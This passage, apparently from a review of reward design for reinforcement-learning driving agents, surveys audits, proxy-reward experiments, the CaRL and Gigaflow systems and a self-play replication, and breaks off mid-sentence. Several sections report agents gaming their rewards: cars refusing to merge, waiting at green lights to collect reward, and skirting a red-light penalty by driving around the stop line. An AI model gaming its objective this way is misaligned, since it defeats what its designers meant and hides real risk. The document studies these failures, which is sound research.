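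The paper does not test this schedule and lists doing so as future work. Learning from it would be difficult, partly because crashes become rare as the agent improves. At 60 km/h and ten decisions a second, a car that matches the US average would crash about once in 500 million decisions, so it would learn very little about which decisions were dangerous. The scale of the rewards is another problem. Dividing every reward by 829,000 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but each kilometre then earns about 0.0000012 points, and small errors in the value function could easily be larger than that.

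The Farama Foundation, which maintains the driving simulator highway-env, forbids negative rewards in most of the simulator's environments because, like the penalty for delay discussed earlier, they can make an immediate crash the better choice. Keeping every reward between 0 and 1 removes that incentive. But the return from a crash can then never fall below zero, so the agent has to be rewarded for driving cautiously if it is to prefer that to crashing.

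### Has practice improved?

More recent reviews repeat many of the audit's complaints. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term was a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a slow bump as for a fast impact with a pedestrian and does not cover near misses. Nine papers left out comfort. None enforced speed limits strictly, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather.

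Most of the papers added the terms together without explicit weights. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this gives safety and progress equal importance, although terms with larger values still count for more in an unweighted sum. Other papers used weights set by hand. One ranked four goals in strict order, with a threshold for each.

The reviewers found no general method for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, and they doubt that people can apply all of them by hand in complex traffic. They suggest building on programs that automatically generate dangerous situations. Several papers appear in both the review and the audit. The review does not calculate returns, so it cannot show whether newer rewards would still give a crash a higher return than staying parked.

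Researchers were still making much the same complaint in 2025. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that reward design has received too little attention and that researchers have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions. They propose a reward that also accounts for the risk before a collision. Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, cover about 100 papers that use CARLA and still list sparse rewards and safety guarantees as open problems. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, set out to explain how the reward and other design choices should follow from the driving task, guidance that earlier designers lacked.

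All this is evidence that researchers have become more aware of the problem and that some have better proposals, but it is weak evidence about ordinary practice. Designers could at least run the simplest checks themselves. In the MetaDrive simulator, for example, users can set the bonus for arriving and the penalties for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle. They can use these numbers and the reward for progress to estimate the indifference point before training.

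### The people who write rewards

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, then changed the weights or terms and retrained until they were satisfied. This process probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward.

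Designing a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the conditions of the test. A designer may test many versions in short training runs and then train the final one for much longer, which gives the agent time to find behaviour that the designer never saw. Tuning a reward with one learning algorithm also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, and when the designer has learned something about what people want by watching the agent.

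In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study that imitated their normal work. They found the same overfitting, and also that the experts typically judged each combination of situation and action separately, by how good it was relative to the others. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the total reward over the episode, so scores that look sensible one at a time can specify the wrong task when added together.

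Seven of the nine rewards in the audit can score a car higher for driving and then crashing than for standing still. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each second of smooth driving, 0 for each second of standing still, and −100 for a crash. A car that drives smoothly for two minutes and then crashes finishes with 20 points, while a car that never moves finishes with 0.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked whether people without AI expertise would do better by stating a goal than by writing a reward. Fifteen participants watched videos of three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. They tried to describe the behaviour in each video both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking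 each action while a given fact was true. A program then worked out the best behaviour under each reward and compared it with the video.

The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right, but only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 rewards. Participants often listed facts that were true for only part of the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase, and so described a final state that could not occur. When new videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct, although only five people took part. In the main study, participants took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and most found goals easier.

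Another 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were right more than 90% of the time, both for goals and for rewards.

The tasks involved only six or seven facts and no chance events, so nobody had to decide how much crash risk was acceptable. Even so, more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong. The results are encouraging about people's ability to read a small table of points, but they provide little evidence about whether people can predict the behaviour a full driving reward would produce.

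### Other ways to state the objective

Knox and colleagues propose writing every term of a driving reward in money. The reward would be the expected change in net benefit to everyone affected, so the terms could be added without weights. Some of the prices already exist, because government agencies put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar to everyone affected and an average crash does $200,000 of harm (both figures are invented), driving breaks even at one crash per 200,000 km. People who think that rate allows too many crashes can say which price they dispute.

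Other outcomes are hard to value. Breaking the law may lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and it also harms other people. Even progress toward the destination is hard to value. One car might always stop exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both score one half on average if the measure is the share of the route completed, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car. A better measure would have to estimate the value to a passenger of being left at a particular place.

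Designers can also learn the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward R that makes those choices likely:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If 90% of people choose A, the gap between the two rewards is about 2.2 points. This method can capture qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether braking feels alarming, but it is less suited to setting the penalty for a crash. If 999 people in 1,000 prefer a clip without a crash, the gap is still only about 6.9 points. Finding an indifference point would require people to compare gambles, such as a slightly quicker journey with a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, and people find it hard to make such choices consistently.

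It is also hard to tell whether a learned reward is right when nobody has written down the true one. Most of the eight checks still apply, because anyone can calculate what a learned reward gives for a crash. In the conference version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards may be better used to help an agent learn than as specifications to optimise.

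Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2017, called *inverse reward design*. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward is w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

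e^(β × J)

Here J is the true return, measured by w, of a policy trained on w̃ in that environment. β describes how reliably the designer chooses a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery car only on dry roads and writes a reward that does not mention ice. The designer's true reward might ignore ice or penalise it heavily. Both would produce the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no reason to favour either. An ordinary agent that later meets an icy short cut follows the written reward and takes it. An agent that uses inverse reward design can consider both possibilities and go around the ice, which is acceptable under either. The original example of inverse reward design was a robot whose designer had thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava.

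The method takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider how it would have behaved under many other rewards. The agent also needs some way to recognise that ice is a new feature, and if it avoids everything its designer did not consider, it may end up as overcautious as the car that never leaves its parking space. But the method does suggest a more sensible way to interpret a small crash penalty. If a car trained with a penalty of 100 never crashed in the simulator, its designer might have been equally satisfied with a penalty of 829,000, so the choice of 100 is very weak evidence of how much risk the designer would accept on a real road.

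## Driving experiments that change the reward

The audit in the previous section compared rewards on paper. Other researchers have trained agents on different rewards in simulated traffic and measured how the driving changed. Their results also depend on factors that a paper comparison leaves out, such as the size of the agent's network and how the algorithm searches for a good policy.

### Proxy rewards and more capable agents

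Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the agents by the true rewards.

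In one traffic task, a slip road joins a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the others. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. A designer could get this reward wrong in three ways.

| Error | Meaning | In the merging task |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right objectives with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
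| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the objective | Average speed instead of average commute time |
| Scope | The measure covers only part of what matters | Average speed only near the merge |

Small networks rewarded for average speed, a seemingly reasonable substitute for commute time, learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks with the same reward learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge.

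An invented example shows why not merging can earn more reward when the reward is average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 m/s and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stays where it is, the other 20 travel at 22 m/s, and the average speed of all 21 rises to almost 21 m/s. But if the car has to wait ten minutes before it can go, the average commute rises from 50 seconds to about 74.

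As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Three of the four traffic proxies showed this pattern. The fourth, which penalised acceleration too little, did no harm.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. In traffic, giving agents finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little and is not among the five. The true reward first rose and then fell.

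In most of the cases tested, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, even in the trained agents that hacked the proxy, so the proxies were not obviously bad. The correlation was negative only when speed replaced commute time.

The researchers built the faulty rewards on purpose, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often designers make such mistakes. The sudden changes matter more, because testing can miss them. A designer who tried the speed proxy only on small networks would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could catch the change by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. For the speed proxy, the best of three such detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, and the worst did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

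### A reward for completing the route

One response to such failures is to make the reward simpler. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving agent of that name in the CARLA simulator with the following reward at each step t:

r_t = RC_t × ∏p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. ∏p_t is the product of several penalty factors, each between 0 and 1. A factor is 1 when the car obeys the relevant rule and lower when the car breaks that rule, for example by speeding. If the car covers 0.1% of the route while a factor of 0.5 applies, it earns 0.05. Serious faults such as collisions end the episode, so the car loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

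The design follows three principles:

1. The total reward is finite. A route contains 100 points, and the car cannot collect any of them twice.
2. The reward specifies what to achieve and leaves the agent to work out how.
3. The best possible drive under the reward is also the best possible drive under the benchmark's score.

The third principle covers only perfect drives, so it does not guarantee a sensible ranking of imperfect ones. Without discounting, a parked car earns 0, a car that crashes halfway earns 49, and a complete drive earns 100. CaRL's reward therefore ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, the same fault found in seven of the nine rewards in the audit. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a beginner would not lose points by starting to drive.

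The reward has no term for speed either, because the discount factor already makes the agent hurry. One can estimate how much risk this encourages from a car driving at 36 km/h on a 1 km training route, which earns 0.1 points per step. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, its future progress is worth about 10 points until it nears the end. Waiting for one second reduces this to 9.04. Going at once, with probability p of an immediate crash, is worth 10(1 − p) − p, which is better than waiting if p is below about 8.7%. This threshold is close to the 9.6% for the terminal reward discussed earlier. The calculation ignores the penalty factors, one of which applies when a collision is close.

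### Larger batches and the older reward

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one used by Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. Each term compares the car with an ideal calculated by hand-written rules, so the agent gets detailed guidance at every step.

The experiment varied the *mini-batch size*, the number of samples the algorithm averages for each adjustment to the network. Large batches are useful because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over five training runs, of the *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for every infraction.

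| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's weighted sum | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped with small batches, as one would expect of shaping, but with large batches the agent trained on it stayed still on many routes. A stationary car is in a good position and faces the right way, so it loses only the points for speed. An agent that starts moving before it has learned to steer risks losing the points for position and direction too. Standing still is therefore a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would be much better.

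Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more samples removes some of the randomness that would otherwise push the agent out of this trap. Some of the failure may also have been slow learning, since larger batches mean fewer adjustments for the same amount of data. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. CaRL's reward avoids the trap because a stationary car earns nothing.

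When each reward is tested at its better batch size, the results are close, at 38 and 34. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the simple reward works with large batches than that it produces better driving by itself.

### Waiting at green lights

Some agents trained on Roach's reward learned to stop at green lights and stay there. The speed term rewards the car for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car waiting at one receives the full speed reward at every step.

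Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives one point per step at ten steps a second. A car that never moves collects the 300 points from the red phase, out of 350 available in each cycle. Driving on could earn more, but the car might crash and lose all its future reward. With γ = 0.99, points five seconds away keep about 60% of their value, so it is worth waiting through the green light for the next red one.

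This behaviour appeared early, after about two million samples. Many agents later stopped doing it but still showed traces of it. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that such agents were trying to catch the next red light.

The speed term was meant to teach good driving, which includes stopping at red lights. But the agent can indefinitely collect the reward for stopping, much as the boat in CoastRunners could keep hitting the same targets. Under CaRL's reward, a car that waits at a green light earns nothing until it moves.

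### More data and a rule-based rival

Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million samples with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on eight graphics processors. Its driving score rose from 31 with 10 million samples to 64. The 31 is lower than the 38 in the table because they had given the agent a wider view of the road, which was harder to learn from but let it see fast cars in time. They tested CaRL against four other planners on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km.

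| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, simple reward | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 7 | 39% |

CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, but the 42-point gap between their scores can't be attributed to the reward alone. Changing only Roach's training settings raised its score from 22 to 33. CaRL also had a different network, a wider view and 30 times as much data, and the paper reports no run of the older reward at that scale.

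PDM-Lite had the unrealistic advantage of receiving the type and settings of each upcoming dangerous situation from the simulator. It also had special rules for some of these situations. It drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4, which may have helped it avoid collisions. All five planners received the exact positions of the road users around them, so they did not have to recognise pedestrians from camera images.

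Weighted sums did better in a second simulator, nuPlan, which recreates 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. Its benchmark score is partly a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, obeying the speed limit and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. CaRL with its usual reward, plus a small bonus for each step it survived, scored 91.3 when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The score rose to 93.9 after Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward to use the benchmark's weights and doubled the training data.

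In preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made the agent worse in CARLA, where it could settle into not driving. The starting conditions in nuPlan kept the agent from doing this, because the car starts at the speed of the original human driver and a recorded vehicle may run into it if it stops.

### The driving score as a proxy

CaRL matches its reward to a benchmark score, which is also a proxy for good driving. Jaeger and colleagues use 0.65 as a typical penalty factor for one infraction, so a car that finishes its route after one such infraction scores 65, while a car that stops safely halfway scores 50. If the infraction was a collision, most passengers would prefer the car that stopped.

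The score also depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose a car handles each dangerous situation correctly 84% of the time, always finishes the route, and has its score multiplied by 0.65 after each failure. Its expected score after n situations is

100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)ⁿ

The score is about 56 for ten situations and about 0.6 for ninety. Jaeger and colleagues ran a simulation with these figures because Think2Drive's developers had reported a score of 56.8 on what they called the official test routes. The standard long routes contain about 90 such situations, so Jaeger and colleagues doubt that the developers used those routes unchanged. Their own version of Think2Drive scored 7, but the original code is not public and they had to guess some of the settings.

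Some of CARLA's scoring rules would seem odd on a real road. If another car runs a red light and hits the agent from behind, the benchmark counts the collision against the agent. Comfort does not affect the score. CaRL's reward includes a comfort limit, but the researchers set it loosely because nobody has measured what people find comfortable in CARLA's simulated cars. They also trained the agent in the towns where they tested it, and left transfer to real cars for later work.

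### Penalising risk before a collision

CaRL dropped most of the weighted sum, but other researchers have kept it and tried to fix its safety term. In their 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues added a graded penalty for risk to cover near misses as well as collisions.

The penalty is close to 1 when two vehicles almost touch and fades to nearly 0 at a safe distance. One part uses fixed distances of 2 metres lengthways and half a metre sideways. Another part depends on speed and assumes the worst. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the safe distance is

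vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a is the car's maximum acceleration (6 m/s²), and b is its deceleration under gentle braking (4 m/s²). The formula assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts, and only then brakes. The safe distance is 9.7 metres at 6 m/s and 5.7 metres at 4 m/s, so the agent can reduce the penalty by slowing down long before a collision. For cars on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time left before they would collide.

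The researchers trained agents in CARLA with and without this term and tested them at three junctions that had no traffic lights and had not appeared in training. The figures are percentages of test runs, first without the term and then with it.

| Traffic | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 |
| Medium | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 |
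| Dense | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 |

The paper's summary gives the improvement as 21%, which matches the average fall in the collision rate in percentage points. Relative to the rates without the term, collisions fell by 38% to 45%. The cars' average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell by only 4% in dense traffic, so slower driving alone does not explain the reduction. But the cars left the road much more often, which in dense traffic offset more than half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task.

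### Putting objectives in order

A weighted sum, besides missing some reasonable policies altogether, always lets enough progress make up for a loss of safety. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replaced it with an order of priority: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their agent predicts a separate range of possible returns for each objective and each action. It then chooses an action by elimination:

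1. It compares the actions on safety and removes any that are clearly worse than another.
2. It compares the remaining actions on risk, then on lane keeping, and so on down the list.
3. It picks at random from the actions that are left at the end.

A strict order of objectives can leave the car parked, so the researchers set a tolerance and treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by no more than that amount. Suppose that braking, creeping forward and accelerating have safety scores of 0, −0.1 and −0.9, and the tolerance is 0.2. The agent rules out accelerating but treats the other two as equally safe. If they are also equal on risk and lane keeping, it creeps forward, because that makes more progress. During training, the agent also rules out actions this way when it estimates future returns.

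The main baseline used the same kind of learning algorithm with a weighted sum of the same objectives. The researchers trained each agent three times and tested it at junctions in CARLA that it had not seen.

| Traffic | Reached the goal: weighted sum | Reached the goal: ordered | Collisions: weighted sum | Collisions: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
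| Dense | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The ordered agent's results also varied much less between runs. In dense traffic, the standard deviation of its success rate was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 18 for the baseline.

These gains depended on the tolerance. When the researchers doubled it from 0.2 to 0.4, success in dense traffic fell to 45.5%, hardly better than the weighted sum. When they kept the looser tolerance and compared actions only by their worst predicted outcomes, success fell to 22.4%. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but a poor choice of tolerance or comparison method can undo the benefit.

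The baseline may also have been weak. It used the 2025 paper's weighting scheme with a different learning algorithm, and it collided in 53.8% of dense-traffic runs. The 2025 paper's own agent had collided in only 38.8%, close to the ordered agent's 35.3%, although the 2025 agent left the road far more often.

Both sets of experiments gave the agent simulated camera images and laser scans, a harder test of perception than CaRL's. They covered only junctions without traffic lights, and even the ordered agent crashed in more than a third of its runs in dense traffic.

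### Rewards from written descriptions

All these designers wrote their rewards by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried to obtain a reward from a written description of the task, without running the simulator. In their method, EARS, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Their conversation produces a short list of measurable features, such as average speed, with code to calculate each one.

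The method then generates pairs of outcomes described by these features, for example a faster journey with smaller gaps between cars and a slower one with larger gaps. A language model given the description picks the better outcome in each pair, and the method finds weights that fit these choices. The result is again a weighted sum, but the weights come from comparisons instead of a designer's guess.

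The researchers tested EARS on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks of Pan and colleagues. For each task, they treated two existing rewards as the truth and measured how closely the new reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched each of theirs. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. If there are no ties, a score of 0.2 means the new reward and the existing one put 60% of pairs of runs in the same order.

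In traffic, the results depended on whether the true reward involved a trade-off. When that reward was average speed alone, EARS scored 0.95 from a realistic description. When it balanced speed against safe distances and smooth driving, EARS scored close to 0, and a language model asked to write the reward directly scored 0.27. A much more detailed description, written by another model that had seen the true formula, raised EARS only to 0.20. EARS did better on an insulin task that put the patient's health first, scoring 0.85 from a realistic description, while direct prompting scored 0.27.

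The reward used as the ground truth in the harder traffic task is also questionable. It gives 0 for a step with a collision, but a step without one can score below 0 if the cars brake hard or follow too closely. A method could therefore match this reward's ranking perfectly without capturing what people want from traffic.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not ask people to judge the invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. They also did not train agents on the new rewards, because training on tasks this long takes a lot of computation, so nobody yet knows how cars would drive under those rewards.

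## Driving policies trained by self-play

Most of the agents in the previous section learned among cars that followed fixed rules or replayed a recording. In self-play, copies of the learner drive the other cars, much as AlphaZero played both sides of the board. The other drivers therefore improve as the learner does, and nobody has to script their behavior. This is the closest test so far of whether the approach used in board games works for driving.

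### Why copies may be the wrong company

Chess is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If a player's equilibrium strategy earns v on average in a two-player zero-sum game, it earns at least v against any opponent, because an opponent could lower that average only by doing better themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random averages zero against anyone. A program that finds such a strategy by playing itself doesn't need to know its opponents' habits.

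Drivers who meet on a road mostly want the same thing, to get past each other, and they can do it in several equally good ways. For example, when two cars, A and B, approach each other on an unmarked road, each can keep to its own left or its own right. The rewards below are invented, with car A's listed first.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A keeps left** | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
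| **Car A keeps right** | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

"Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria. If two populations train separately on this reward, chance may lead one to keep left and the other to keep right. Cars then drive perfectly within their own population but crash every time they meet a car from the other. The reward is correct, since it gives −1 for exactly these crashes, but by the end of training neither population had any crashes left to learn from.

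More practice among copies of the policy would not help. If a share q of the traffic keeps right, a car that keeps left earns an average reward of 1 − 2q, and a car that keeps right earns 2q − 1. Keeping left is better whenever q is below one half, and q is close to zero in the left-hand population. On a road full of human drivers who keep right, q is 1, so a car that keeps left averages −1.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving is probably not such a game. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Researchers have tried two remedies: writing more driving conventions into the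 reward, and adding some human driving data to the training.

### Gigaflow's nine reward terms

In the largest published attempt to write conventions into the reward, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained one policy in Gigaflow, a simulator built for self-play. The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in less than ten days on eight graphics processors. At their estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. A single network controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world.

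The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The designers fixed some of the weights, and the simulator draws new values for the others for each agent at the start of each episode.

| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed, but the agent must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | Minus the weight, and minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
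| Leaving the road | Minus the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Minus the weight at each step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Small rewards and penalties for direction and position | 0.00025 to 0.025 for direction, 0.00025 to 0.0075 for position |
| Forward motion | A small reward for moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | Fixed at 0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Minus the weight per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
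| Red light | Minus the weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Time | A tiny penalty, except while the car is stationary | Fixed at 0.000025 per second |

The lane term in the reward determines which side of the road the policy drives on, because every lane on the map has a direction and the policy loses points for driving against it. The designers also mirrored some training maps, so the policy had to follow the map instead of always keeping to the same side. No reward term specifies who should go first at a junction without traffic lights.

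Each agent can observe its own reward weights but not those of other agents. One car may be penalized heavily for collisions and another only lightly, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. Up to 5% of agents are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. An agent therefore cannot assume that the car ahead will do what it would do itself.

### One policy, many drivers

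Because the weights are an input to the network, the policy can be written as

π(a | o, C)

The policy gives the probability of action a, given what the agent observes, o, and its reward weights, C. During training, the agent encounters the same junction with many different values of C, and the network learns to drive so as to earn a high return under each. After training, an operator can change how the policy drives by choosing a different C, without changing the network. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights. For their safety tests, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision and road-edge weights to 3 and the red-light weight to 1, the top of each range.

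The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the indifference point for these drivers. Gigaflow's agents acted every 0.3 seconds in training, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a one-second delay reduces the value of a goal by about 0.33%. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has one goal just ahead, and would lose that goal and incur the penalty if it crashed. With a collision weight of 3, it would lose 5 points in total, so it should accept a crash risk of up to about 1 in 1,500 to save one second. With a weight of 0, it would lose 2 points, and the acceptable risk rises to about 1 in 600.

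Even the cautious setting therefore makes it worthwhile to take far more risk than a human driver should, although far less than the 8.7% estimated for CaRL in the previous section. An indifference point shows which risks are worth taking for a benefit, but a skilled driver may rarely face that tradeoff. A car has no reason to take a risk if it can arrive just as soon without it.

Because discounting makes delayed rewards worth less, the designers also limited simulated red lights to ten seconds. A ten-second wait reduces the value of the goals ahead by about 3%, while a two-minute wait would reduce it by 33%. An agent with four goals just ahead would lose about 1.3 points from the longer wait, more than the largest penalty for running the light. The trained policy still waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive,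 meaning that it responds to the current scene.

### What 17.5 years between incidents means

With the cautious settings, the policy averaged 17.5 simulated years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. That is several times the distance human drivers in the United States average per police-reported crash, but the conditions were much easier. The simulator added no noise to the vehicles' movements, the traffic lights followed a conventional pattern, and each car perceived the others as slightly larger than they were.

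More importantly, all 50 cars in each world were copies of the same cautious driver. A population that always kept left would also do very well in such a test, because every car would follow the same convention.

The policy's results on outside benchmarks are better evidence that it can handle drivers it did not train with. Without training it further, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Other programs controlled the surrounding vehicles. The policy beat the best earlier results on all three, including those of planners designed for a particular benchmark.

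In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers reviewed all of them and blamed nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on recorded pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the incidents.

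The three benchmarks also use different criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score leaves out red-light violations, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise it. A high score on both shows that a policy is versatile, but an operator who sets the reward weights to suit nuPlan may get a policy that is unsuitable for real roads.

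### An attempt to repeat the result

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia hopes to run a self-play policy on a real car in the city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one they studied most closely was trained on 57 years of simulated experience. It scored 29 on one set of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's policy had scored 93.

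The weights changed how the cars drove. Only a tenth of vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved one of them. If the weights had made no difference, the figure would have been about 19%. Raising the road-edge weight made cars leave the road less often only up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an operator can't assume that doubling a weight will make a car twice as careful.

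Sisask and colleagues then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the side road's yield line changed who went first in only one scene. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other reliably without learning the legal rule about who yields. If a human were driving on the main road, a car using this policy might pull out and rely on the human to brake.

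The policy also yielded inconsistently to pedestrians. It stopped for people waiting at a crossing in 39% of test scenes and yielded to people already walking across in 85%, usually by driving behind them.

The researchers have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded, which makes failing to yield hard to penalise. Their red-light rule was easy to check but slightly wrong. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its penalty was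 very similar.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took the opposite approach, giving their agents +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Driving conventions come from a second network, the *anchor*, which the researchers train to predict what a human driver would do next. The smaller anchors learned from only 10 or 30 minutes of recorded driving (30 minutes is about 200 of the nine-second scenes in Waymo's public dataset).

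The anchor is a poor driver by itself, but it gives a probability for each action in any situation. During self-play, the policy pays a penalty for departing from these probabilities. Training minimises

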